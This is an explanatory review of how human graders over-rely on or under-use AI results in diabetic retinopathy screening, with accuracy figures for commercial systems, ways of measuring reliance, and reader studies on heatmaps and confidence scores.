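# Automation bias and the under-use of AI findings in reading diabetic retinopathy scans

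## How are diabetic eye scans read, and where does the AI flag come in?

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. High blood sugar harms these vessels until they leak, close up or grow where they should not. The early stages rarely affect sight, so many countries regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. In the UK in 2017, about a third of people with diabetes aged 12 and over had some retinopathy and about one in eight had a form that threatened their sight, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review of the evidence on AI grading.

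Someone has to read all these photographs, more than 12 million a year in England alone. Software that sorts diseased eyes from healthy ones could take over much of that work, and some services already use it. In many of these services, a person still makes the final decision on images the AI flags. That person can err by accepting a wrong AI result or by dismissing a correct one.

### What a reader looks for

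The usual image is a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the retina taken through the pupil. Screeners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland widen the pupil with drops, then take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula (the central patch that gives sharp vision) and one on the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). Screeners in Scotland take one per eye and use drops only when a small pupil spoils the picture.

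The earliest sign of diabetic retinopathy is usually a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall that shows up as a red dot. Haemorrhages, where blood has escaped from a vessel, range from dots to larger blots. Leaking fluid leaves exudates, which are yellowish deposits of fat and protein. In advanced disease, vessels have closed and parts of the retina lack blood, and new vessels grow on the optic disc or elsewhere. These new vessels are fragile, bleed easily and can form scars that pull the retina loose.

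Graders use the signs in a scan to grade retinopathy on a five-step international scale. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, Karabeg, Petrovski and colleagues (2025) used this scale to test AI grading on patients in Oslo.

| Step | Grade | What the photograph shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No DR | No visible change |
| 1 | Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms or dot haemorrhages only |
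| 2 | Moderate non-proliferative | More than mild, less than severe |
| 3 | Severe non-proliferative | Extensive haemorrhages within the retina, veins with a beaded outline, or prominent abnormal small vessels |
| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina |

Graders need to judge the macula separately, because fluid can collect there and blur sight while the rest of the retina looks only mildly affected. A flat photograph cannot show this swelling, so graders treat exudates within one disc diameter of the macular centre as a sign of it. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina in cross-section, shows the swelling directly.

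A case is referable when the disease is severe enough for the screening service to send the patient to a specialist. That usually means moderate retinopathy or worse, or disease at the macula. England grades the retina from R0 to R3 and the macula as M0 or M1. R2, R3 and M1 are referable, while patients with R0M0 or R1M0 return for routine screening in one or two years. In the English guidance printed in *Ethnic Variations in the Prevalence of Diabetic Retinopathy in People with Diabetes* (2012), R1 covers both mild and moderate non-proliferative disease, so some eyes that are referable on the international scale would go back to routine screening in England. Accuracy figures for "referable DR" from different countries are therefore not strictly comparable.

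### Who does the reading

In the UK the first reader is a trained grader, who need not be a doctor. In England a primary grader assesses every set of images. A secondary grader re-reads the sets marked R1, R2 or M1, plus a random 10% of those marked clear, and an arbitration grader settles disagreements. Sets that show proliferative disease, or that are too poor to grade, go straight to a grader who decides on referral. Positive images were already read a second time before AI was introduced, but with AI the first positive comes from software instead of a grader.

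Other countries divide the work differently. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* describes Thailand's national programme, in which trained graders in each region decide who sees an ophthalmologist. According to *Teleophthalmology and retina*, ophthalmologists do the grading in Iceland's programme, which dates from 1980, and read the photographs in the mobile service that Stockholm introduced in 1990. In the Oslo study, an ophthalmologist, an optometrist and ophthalmic nurses graded together at one screen.

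None of these accounts mentions radiologists, who read X-rays, mammograms and CT scans. Most of the evidence on how radiologists respond to AI comes from images of that kind, so it applies to DR only indirectly.

### What appears on the screen

The simplest AI output is one of three labels: disease, no disease, or ungradable. Some products give more detail, such as EyeArt, from the American company Eyenuk, which reports a severity grade on either the international or the English scale. It also gives a separate result for swelling at the macula, based on nearby exudates.

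The AI usually assigns its label by computing a confidence score for the image and flagging the image if the score passes a threshold. The score equals the chance that the image shows disease only if the model is well calibrated for the patients being screened, meaning that about 80 of every 100 images scored 0.8 show disease. A grader who sees "0.8" on the screen cannot check the model's calibration from the image.

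Other displays mark places in the photograph, with boxes around suspected lesions or a heatmap colouring the regions that most influenced the output. This suited older software, which searched for specific lesions. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (Goatman, Charnley and colleagues, 2011) compared a version that detected only microaneurysms with one that also detected blot haemorrhages and exudates. Deep-learning systems, which most recent products use, learn from labelled images without a list of lesions. Their heatmaps are reconstructed after the fact, and a bright patch may not match anything a grader would recognise. A grader given only a label has even less to go on and must search every photograph in the set for whatever triggered the flag.

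### Two ways to misuse a flag

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated result more weight than it deserves, and to check less because of it. It can lead to an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong AI result. Suppose the software flags an older patient whose retina has drusen, pale deposits that come with age and are unrelated to diabetes. The grader sees the flag, mistakes the drusen for exudates and refers a patient who did not need it. Karabeg and colleagues cite earlier EyeArt research suggesting that drusen, laser scars and image artefacts cause false flags, though they found no such changes in their own images.

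Automation bias can also produce an error of omission, in which the grader misses a finding because the AI did not flag it. For example, a grader who sees the label "no disease" might only glance at the photograph and miss a small tuft of new vessels at the edge of the optic disc.

Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a grader whose own reading is wrong rejects a correct AI result. For example, the software correctly flags exudates close to the macular centre, but the grader judges the macula clear and overrules the flag, and the patient's disease goes untreated for another year or two. This can happen without any hostility to machines, because a grader who has rightly rejected thirty flags that morning has some reason to expect the next one to be false too.

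Neither failure is visible in the final grade alone, because graders also misread images without AI. Distinguishing these errors from ordinary misreadings requires knowing what the grader would have concluded unaided.

### Four arrangements

Which of these errors can occur depends on where the AI stands in relation to the human reader.

With **autonomous AI**, the software's result stands without a clinician reading the image. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared three such products, which the trade journal Retinal Physician lists as LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, the software returns a result during the visit, and a positive result leads to a referral. A community health provider in New Hampshire has begun using LumineticsCore this way in a pilot due to run until December 2028, according to Head Topics' *New Hampshire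 FQHC Deploys AI for Diabetes Eye Screening*. AEYE Health (2026), the maker of AEYE-DS, advertises that results enter the patient's record within seconds without physician interpretation, and that positive results alert ophthalmology. Since no clinician reads the image, over-reliance on the AI cannot cause a reading error, and a missed case is a failure of the software. Human error can still occur later, if staff do not act on a correct referral.

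Scotland introduced automated triage in 2011, using AI to filter scans before human grading. A program called iGradingM assesses every image set first, sends those with any sign of DR or with ungradable images to human graders, and removes the rest from the queue. If it wrongly removes an eye, the miss is the software's rather than automation bias by an individual grader, though one could say that the service as a whole has stopped checking. This risk is real, because reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee rated iGradingM as less sensitive than human graders for detecting any DR. Graders can still mistake a harmless speck for disease or dismiss a real lesion in the images they receive.

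**AI shown during the human reading.** The grader sees the photograph and the AI output together and makes the final grade. All the errors described above are possible here. Omission is a particular danger because the grader also reads images that the AI has labelled "no disease". This is the standard set-up in reader studies, experiments in which clinicians read a fixed set of images with and without AI. It is hard to name a DR screening service that works this way. Scotland, Portugal and Singapore all use AI to sort images, not to advise graders as they read.

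In **human over-read of AI-positive images**, a person reads the images that the AI has flagged and confirms or overrules each flag. The reader can err by confirming a false flag or dismissing a true one. The over-read is often the second stage of a filtering process, as it is in Scotland, and Retinal Physician describes Singapore's national use of SELENA+ as semi-automated triage. For England, a proposal that the UK National Screening Committee received in 2024 would replace the primary grader with AI and send positive and ungradable sets, with a random 10% of negatives, to the secondary grader. The committee did not recommend automated grading as of May 2026, and it took comments on the new evidence until 3 August, according to its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026).

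The harm one wrong dismissal can do depends on how the over-read is set up. Under the English proposal, a case can go to arbitration if the secondary grader overrules the AI, so a wrongly rejected flag may be read again. In Scotland, the first human grader passes on only the images they confirm as abnormal or ungradable, so one person's wrong dismissal can end the review. Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee also consider placing the AI before England's primary graders. This would keep every level of human grading, but most of the image sets that the primary grader then marked clear would not get a second look.

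### How accurate current systems are

The sensitivity of a test is the share of diseased cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it leaves unflagged, and the false-positive rate is whatever remains of those cases. A grader doing an over-read cares more about positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really have the disease. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives, TN for true negatives and FN for false negatives:

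- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. When few patients have it, false flags will outnumber true ones even if the false-positive rate is modest.

The best evidence on diabetic retinopathy algorithms comes from *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation in The Lancet Digital Health that was independent of the vendors. Eight of the 25 invited companies took part, and the researchers ran all eight systems on images from consecutive screening visits to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022. The analysis covered 201,438 visits by people of widely varied ethnicity and age. None of the systems had been trained on these images, and the companies had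 no access to the human grades. The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye.

| System | Sensitivity for referable DR | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value | Share of all visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 16.9% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 26.1% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 18.5% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
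| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 22.1% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 39.4% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 47.0% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |

The systems differ so widely in accuracy that they can hardly be treated as one kind of tool. Among 1,000 patients with gradable images, about 125 would have referable disease at the rate seen in this population. NEC's system would flag about 123 of those 125, but also about 608 of the other 875. MONA would flag about 105 of the 125 and 118 of the others. A grader using NEC's system would therefore see about five unneeded flags for every useful one, while a grader using MONA would see roughly one. The two graders would probably come to treat flags differently.

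In this evaluation, a flag meant that the software had found some form of DR or could not assess the image, but the table counts a flag as a false positive whenever the eye did not have referable DR. Many of the false positives were therefore eyes with mild retinopathy, which the software correctly flagged as diseased but which did not need referral. By the paper's figures, these eyes account for about three quarters of MONA's false positives but only a third of NEC's. Among eyes with no retinopathy, the false-positive rate ranged from 4.3% for MONA to 61.4% for NEC.

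The systems were much better at detecting the retinopathy most likely to cause blindness. They flagged 96.7% to 99.8% of moderate-to-severe non-proliferative cases and 95.8% to 99.5% of proliferative ones. Most of the variation in overall sensitivity came from milder retinopathy with signs at the macula, for which sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. Results for the more serious grades were largely consistent across ethnic groups. Age made more difference. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease fell from 90.2% in patients under 30 to 76.2% in those 75 and over, probably because cataracts and small pupils spoil the photographs.

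Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did as well as primary human graders, or better, on the more serious grades, though this depends somewhat on the measure. Primary graders marked 95.4% of the moderate-to-severe non-proliferative cases as referable, and all eight systems did better. But the graders recorded at least some retinopathy in 99.4% of these cases, which is closer to what an AI flag means, and only three systems exceeded that figure. The comparison also favours the human graders, because nobody rechecked most of the sets they had marked clear, so a case missed there would count as healthy in the reference standard. The eight companies chose to take part, however, so systems that would have done badly may be missing.

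A much smaller study in Oslo, by Karabeg and colleagues, suggests a similar pattern of false flags. An older version of EyeArt graded 25.5% of 247 eyes as referable, compared with 11.7% for the human consensus. One of the researchers works for Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt.

Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee judged that three of the eight AI systems (EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC) matched human graders in sensitivity for referable DR but had lower specificity. If one of them replaced the primary grader in England, secondary graders would receive many more images that need no referral. The reviewers found only limited evidence on how those graders would respond, and recommend measuring this in a live NHS trial.

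## How can over-reliance and under-reliance be told apart and measured?

To judge how a grader used an AI result, researchers need to know what the grader would have concluded unaided, what the AI concluded, and what the grader finally decided. Each can be right or wrong against the reference standard, the diagnosis researchers treat as the truth. Of the eight possible combinations, one is over-reliance and another is under-reliance.

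### The eight combinations

A lung pathology trial provides figures for all eight. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases from digital slides, once with an AI result on the screen and once without, four weeks apart. This is indirect evidence for diabetic retinopathy (DR), but the same method of counting works for retinal images. Pairing each pathologist's two readings of a case gives 5,264 pairs, and the counts below are derived from the trial's published breakdown.

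| Reading without AI | AI result | Final reading with AI | What it amounts to | Pairs in the lung trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Shared success | 4,327 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Slip | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Useful correction | 473 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 324 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified override | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 12 |
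| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Independent correction | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error | 82 |

A useful correction occurs when a grader overlooks exudates near the macula, sees the software's flag, looks again and refers the patient. A justified override occurs when the software flags harmless drusen and the grader, who would have recognised them without the software, rejects the flag.

Reliance shows clearly only in the four rows where the unaided reading or the AI result is right, but not both. When the two agree, graders usually give the same final answer whether they trust the AI or ignore it.

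### Choosing the denominator

Two rates summarise those four rows:

- over-reliance rate = over-reliance / (over-reliance + justified overrides)
- under-reliance rate = under-reliance / (under-reliance + useful corrections)

The over-reliance rate uses only readings that were right without AI, because a wrong AI result can't spoil a reading that was already wrong. The under-reliance rate uses only readings that were wrong without AI, because the others had no error to correct. In the lung trial, the over-reliance rate was 35% (12 out of 34) and the under-reliance rate was 41% (324 out of 797).

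*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four outcomes with slightly different names. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports success rates instead of failure rates. Its "relative self-reliance" is one minus the over-reliance rate, and its "relative AI reliance" is one minus the under-reliance rate.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three schemes for classifying reliance. Ten used the four outcomes above. Another ten used an older scheme in which any wrong final answer after wrong AI advice counts as over-reliance, even if the person would have been wrong anyway. The other two used a scheme in which a useful correction is called "beneficial over-reliance".

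A published figure for over-reliance or automation bias therefore means little without its denominator. The lung trial alone yields four candidates:

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final readings that match a wrong AI result, out of all readings with a wrong AI result | 93 / 120 | 77.5% |
| Right readings that turned wrong to match the AI, out of right readings with a wrong AI result | 12 / 34 | 35.3% |
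| The same 12 readings, out of all readings with a wrong AI result | 12 / 120 | 10.0% |
| The same 12 readings, out of all readings with AI | 12 / 5,264 | 0.2% |

The 0.2% is how often this kind of harm occurred in the trial. The 35.3% is the better guide to how easily a wrong AI result sways a pathologist who would have been right, but it is based on few cases. All eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 readings with a wrong AI result came from only 15 cases. A different 15 could have given a quite different rate.

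Asking clinicians how much they trust the software does not solve these problems. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may say they highly trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

### Why agreement with a wrong result does not prove bias

When the AI was wrong, pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of 120 readings (the 77.5% in the table). In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 readings went from right to wrong.

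The likely explanation is that the same cases were hard for everyone. Without AI, pathologists were right in 34 of the 120 readings (28%), compared with 83% across the whole trial. The same is probably true of retinal images, since a cataract that blurs the photograph makes it harder for both the software and the grader to read.

The 81 shared errors may still include some harm from the AI. A pathologist who was wrong at first might have had doubts and looked again, but a matching answer from the AI could have removed those doubts. The 12 apparent cases of over-reliance may include some that had nothing to do with the AI. In the trial as a whole, 32 readings were right without AI and wrong with it, and in 20 of them the AI was right. Following the AI cannot explain those 20 errors, so pathologists evidently changed their answers between sessions for other reasons too.

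Frequently following the AI can also be sensible. Someone who cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones may still do best by following all of them, if the AI is right more often than they are. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good recommendations from bad separately. It measures the losses from the wrong level of reliance and from failing to tell recommendations apart, using what a perfectly rational decision-maker would achieve as the benchmark.

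In the lung trial, the AI was right in 97.7% of readings and the pathologists using it were right in 91.7%, so they would have scored higher by accepting every result. They lost 324 correct diagnoses through under-reliance and at most 12 through over-reliance. Guo and colleagues still draw attention to the high rate at which pathologists adopted wrong results. Their concern is reasonable, because the trial took place at a single institution, and over-reliance would account for a larger share of the lost diagnoses at a hospital where the AI erred more often.

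### A second pathology study, with a 7% rate

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tried to separate automation bias from other errors by counting only right answers that turned wrong after wrong AI advice. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate shown. They counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires.

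In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, the participant switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. The switch was helpful in 29 readings and harmful in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 readings and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. They note that an earlier review of other medical tasks found rates of 6% to 11%.

The same calculation gives 0.2% in the lung trial, but this roughly thirtyfold difference doesn't show how much more readily Rosbach's participants accepted wrong advice, because they received it far more often. Their AI made substantial errors on about half the images, while the lung AI was wrong in 2.3% of readings. The chance that wrong advice overturns a right answer must be higher than 7%, because the 560 readings include many in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong.

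Counting right and wrong answers also misses partial influence. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

- weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.51 using a variant of this measure.

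A ten-second countdown on half the images raised the weight participants gave the AI's advice from 0.48 to 0.54. Harmful switches did not become more frequent, but they ended further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. Counting only switches would therefore have shown no effect of time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less.

### What each study design can detect

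The most direct way to observe reliance is to have readers commit to an answer, then show them the AI result and let them revise, so that researchers can see each change of mind. Raees and Papangelis found some version of this method in 20 of their 22 experiments, though nearly all the participants were lay people.

This design is poor at detecting errors of omission, because readers have already searched the whole image before they learn that the AI found nothing. Committing to an answer may also make readers more careful, or less willing to change it. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which includes making people decide before they see the advice, among the methods that have improved reliance. Such a study may therefore underestimate over-reliance in a service that shows the AI's flags from the start. Some readers would change their answer on any second look, so a good study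 also gives a comparison group a second look without AI.

Showing the AI result from the start is closer to ordinary assistive use, and readers may stop searching early when they see a "no disease" label, as they might in a clinic. But researchers then have no unaided reading of the same image by the same person, so they can only compare averages. Suppose 20% of graders miss a lesion when they read unaided, and 35% of a similar group miss it when shown a false "no disease" label. The label probably caused the 15-point increase, but researchers can't tell which graders it misled, or how many others looked harder because they distrusted it.

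In a crossover study, each person reads every image both with and without AI, with a washout period in between that is long enough for memories to fade. Researchers get an unaided reading from the same person and can still show the AI result from the start. But graders sometimes read the same image differently in different sessions. If a grader would reverse 10% of correct readings of borderline photographs from one session to the next, researchers will measure about 10% over-reliance on such photographs when the AI is wrong, even if the AI has no influence. A second unaided session would show how much of the change is ordinary inconsistency.

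The order of sessions also matters. All of Rosbach's participants read unaided first, so practice could explain some of the difference between their sessions. Guo and colleagues randomised the order, so half of their pathologists gave their "unaided" reading after seeing the AI result. When they compared the two groups in the first session only, the benefit of AI was about the same. This comparison supports the overall benefit, but it cannot confirm the 12 cases of over-reliance, because identifying those requires both sessions.

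Researchers can also combine designs. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without AI, 28 days apart. In the AI session, they also gave an answer before the AI result appeared. Those first answers were 60.4% accurate, the same as in the session without AI, so the extra step did not visibly change how well they read unaided. The students had no medical training, but a study of DR graders could use the same procedure.

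An over-read of AI-positive images is harder to study. Scotland's graders see only the images the software passes on, so they can tell that it flagged every image in their queue. Hiding the label would not produce an unaided reading. To get one, researchers would have to mix unflagged images into the queue without telling the graders which they were.

### Enriched case sets and disputed diagnoses

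Most people who attend screening do not have referable DR, so a small random sample would contain few diseased eyes and even fewer AI errors. Researchers often choose image sets with more of both. In the knee study, half the X-rays showed osteoarthritis according to the original labels, and the researchers chose images so that the AI would be wrong on 15 of the 50.

Enrichment gives researchers more errors to study, but it also changes what participants learn about the AI. Readers who often notice the software's mistakes may start to distrust it. A high share of diseased images has the opposite effect, because more of the AI's flags are correct than would be in a clinic. The choice of images also determines which mistakes readers can make. After experts regraded the knee X-rays, the AI had no false positives left among the clearly healthy knees, so participants had none to accept in that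 group.

That regrading also shows how much the results depend on the reference standard. Baltay and colleagues had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the X-rays again. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate and changed five others from healthy to diseased. Under the original labels, AI had raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. On the 27 images that the panel could classify, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and in the main analysis this difference could be due to chance.

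The share of readings that agreed with a wrong AI result fell from 15.6% to 7.8%. About half of this drop came from leaving out the indeterminate images and about half from the new labels. Both figures include shared errors, so they are not over-reliance rates in the narrower sense. Some of the panel's grades may also be wrong, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images.

Some DR cases are disputed, such as eyes on the border between mild and moderate retinopathy. If the software flags one of these eyes as referable but its reference grade is mild, a grader who accepts the flag may count as over-reliant. Under a slightly different standard, the same decision would count as a useful correction. The reference standard can also miss disease, as it may have in the North East London evaluation, in which case some flags counted as false are real findings.

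### A worked screening example

Suppose 1,000 patients attend screening and 10% have referable DR. An AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of the 100 patients with referable DR and 90 of the 900 without it, so half of its flags are correct.

Suppose a grader checks every flag, wrongly dismisses 10% of the true ones and wrongly accepts 30% of the false ones. The table shows the results for this population and for one where only 3% have referable DR.

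| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have referable DR | 3% have referable DR |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 90 | 27 |
| False flags | 90 | 97 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 22% |
| Patients the AI misses | 10 | 3 |
| Patients missed because the grader dismisses a true flag | 9 | about 3 |
| Needless referrals because the grader accepts a false flag | 27 | about 29 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 75% | 46% |

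At 10% prevalence, the grader spares 63 patients a needless referral but nearly doubles the number of missed patients, from 10 to 19. That is seven needless referrals avoided for each extra patient missed, compared with about 25 at 3% prevalence. The AI and the grader each behave the same way in both populations, so the difference comes entirely from how common the disease is.

A grader who sees so many false flags may start to dismiss more of the true ones too. If the share of true flags dismissed rose from 10% to 30% in the 3% population, the grader would miss about eight patients per 1,000 instead of three. The AI would miss another three in either case.

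These dismissals and acceptances are errors in the final reading, but not all of them count as under-reliance or over-reliance. For example, some graders who accept a false flag would have referred the patient without the AI.

### Why a high confidence score is not the patient's chance of disease

A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of referable DR only if the model is well calibrated. Researchers check this by grouping images with similar scores and counting how many in each group show the disease.

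A model can pass this test on one population and fail it on another. Suppose it was calibrated on a set of images in which half the eyes had referable DR, and a screening service then uses it where the disease is rarer. Provided that diseased and healthy eyes look the same in both places, a correction is possible using odds, which are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

- corrected odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of disease in the new population / odds of disease in the calibration set)

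A score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1. The odds of disease in the calibration set were 1 to 1, so this score multiplies the odds by nine. Where 10% of patients have referable DR, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to a corrected 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance of disease. Where 3% have it, the chance is about 22%. These figures match the shares of correct flags in the worked example, because a flag from a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity also multiplies the odds by nine.

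A model that is well calibrated overall can still be poorly calibrated for a particular group. If cataracts make its scores less reliable in older patients, the average may not show the problem because the scores for younger patients are accurate.

The number on the screen may refer to the model's chosen answer rather than to the probability of disease, so that "95%" beside "no disease" means a 5% chance of disease. The knee study used another scale, which showed how far the model's output was from the point where it was undecided. An output of 0.6 in favour of osteoarthritis appeared as 20% confidence, which a student could easily have read as a 20% chance that the AI was right.

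An imperfect confidence score can still help a grader decide which results to question. In the lung trial, Guo and colleagues sorted the cases into three groups by the model's confidence, which the pathologists had not seen. The model was slightly underconfident in the lowest group, where its average score was 0.89 but it was right 93.8% of the time. That group contained all 15 cases the model got wrong, but also 227 it got right, so a pathologist who rejected every low-confidence result would have rejected about 15 correct answers for each wrong one.

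## What happens when ophthalmologists grade diabetic retinopathy with AI?

Ophthalmologists grade more accurately on average when they use AI. In every experiment described here, readers did better when they saw the AI's result, though adding an explanation sometimes reduced the improvement. Doctors with less training in eye disease also did better with AI, and they had more room to improve.

Averages do not show how readers handled the AI's mistakes, and most of these experiments report little about that. In all of them, readers also see the AI result while reading a mix of flagged and unflagged images. None reproduces an over-read like Scotland's, in which graders see only what the software passes on to them.

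### Google's experiment with ten ophthalmologists

Rory Sayres and colleagues at Google published an early landmark study in *Ophthalmology* in 2019. Ten physicians graded 1,796 fundus photographs for DR on the five-step international scale. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one had just finished specialist training, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019). About 70% of the photographs showed no DR, so the mix was closer to real screening than in most reader studies.

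The physicians graded photographs in three conditions: with no help, with the model's score for each of the five grades, and with those scores plus a heatmap. Google produced the heatmap with a method called integrated gradients, which turns a blank image into the photograph in small steps and adds up how much each pixel shifts the model's score along the way.

In an earlier version of the study, with nine readers and 1,804 images, each doctor saw a given photograph in only one condition, according to the abstract (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*). The study therefore compared different doctors grading the same photograph, which can show that the AI helped but not which doctors it misled.

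For moderate non-proliferative DR or worse, the results were:

| | Unaided | AI grades | AI grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Suppose 1,000 patients attend screening and 100 of them have referable DR. At these rates, showing readers the AI's grades would help them find eight more of the 100 but lead to four or five more needless referrals. I think that benefit outweighs the harm. Adding the heatmap would help them find about one more patient and lead to another five needless referrals, which is a much less obvious improvement.

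Naming the exact grade was harder. In the earlier version, unaided readers graded 47.5% of the diseased eyes correctly. This rose to 56.9% with the AI's grades and 61.5% with both grades and heatmaps, while the model alone graded 57.5% correctly. Many of the remaining errors may have been off by only one grade, which would matter less to the patient unless it changed whether they were referred. Taly and colleagues found that in most cases the heatmap added nothing to the grades. It helped when the model was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and in proliferative disease with signs that readers often missed, such as scars from earlier laser treatment.

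With each added layer of help, readers became more confident but slower. Nale (2018), reporting a conference talk by Sayres on the earlier version, puts the extra time at 10 to 30 seconds per image, or about 17 to 50 minutes per 100 images. Readers sped up in all conditions as the experiment went on, and they did not know they were being timed. The slowdown is mildly reassuring, since people who just copied the AI's answer would probably have become faster, but it may also reflect the extra information on the screen.

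### Heatmaps and healthy eyes

Ophthalmology 360, a trade outlet, reports that adding heatmaps improved accuracy on eyes with DR but lowered it on eyes without DR. A review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, attributes the lower accuracy on eyes without DR to the model's assistance in general and notes that readers could switch the assistance on and off.

One likely reason is that the method ranks pixels by influence, so it always highlights something, even in a healthy eye. There, the brightest patch may be a harmless speck or a reflection. A reader who would otherwise have passed over a speck now looks again, and can easily mistake it for a microaneurysm. Specificity for referable disease barely changed, so many of these errors were probably grades of "mild". A patient wrongly graded mild usually stays in routine screening, so the harm would be smaller than the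 loss of accuracy suggests.

A randomised experiment in Mexico found a larger effect of the same kind. Noriega, Meizner and colleagues (2021), in *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*, asked 17 ophthalmologists training as retina specialists to sort photographs into referable and non-referable. Each read 15 images without AI, then 30 more with it. For those 30, the display alternated at random between the AI's answer alone and the answer with the AI's confidence level and a heatmap.

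| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Readers with the AI's answer | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Readers with answer, confidence and heatmap | 91.5% | 79.0% |
| AI alone | 95.2% | 90.0% |

The comparison between the two displays is the most trustworthy part of this experiment because the display was chosen at random. The unaided readings always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement with AI. With the fuller display, readers called 21% of the non-referable eyes referable, about twice the rate with the bare answer. Each condition had only 255 readings, roughly half of them of non-referable eyes. A simple calculation suggests that chance could explain the fall in specificity from 86.8% without AI to 79% with the fuller display, but less easily the gap between the two displays.

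It is also unclear which part of the display caused the problem. Some participants told Noriega and colleagues that the heatmaps were useful but the confidence bar was confusing. The heatmap coloured any area that counted towards a referable result, even when the AI's overall answer was "non-referable", so a reader could easily have mistaken the colours for a warning.

The images were also unrepresentative. Of the 50 non-referable eyes, 49 had no retinopathy and only one had mild disease. Real screening includes many mild cases close to the referral threshold, which are harder for both the AI and the reader to grade.

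### General ophthalmologists and retina specialists

In the Google study, the benefit of AI depended on the reader's specialty. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that without AI, general ophthalmologists were significantly less accurate than the model, while retina specialists were about as accurate. With AI, the general ophthalmologists matched the model, and the retina specialists began to exceed it.

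To beat the model, a reader has to reject some of its results and be right more often than wrong in doing so. The specialists seem to have done this. The general ophthalmologists, who matched the model, may have accepted nearly all of its results or rejected correct and incorrect ones in equal numbers.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), published by Google, gives two examples of what a specialist might gain from seeing the model's scores and not just a label. In the first, two of three unaided doctors missed proliferative disease in an eye, while all three who saw the model's correct prediction caught it.

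In the second example, the eye had moderate DR, but the model gave its highest score to "no DR". Two of the three unaided doctors also graded the eye as having no DR. All three doctors who saw the model's scores graded it correctly, apparently because the model also gave some weight to moderate DR, which made them look more closely. If they had seen only the top-scoring label, "no DR", they might have accepted it.

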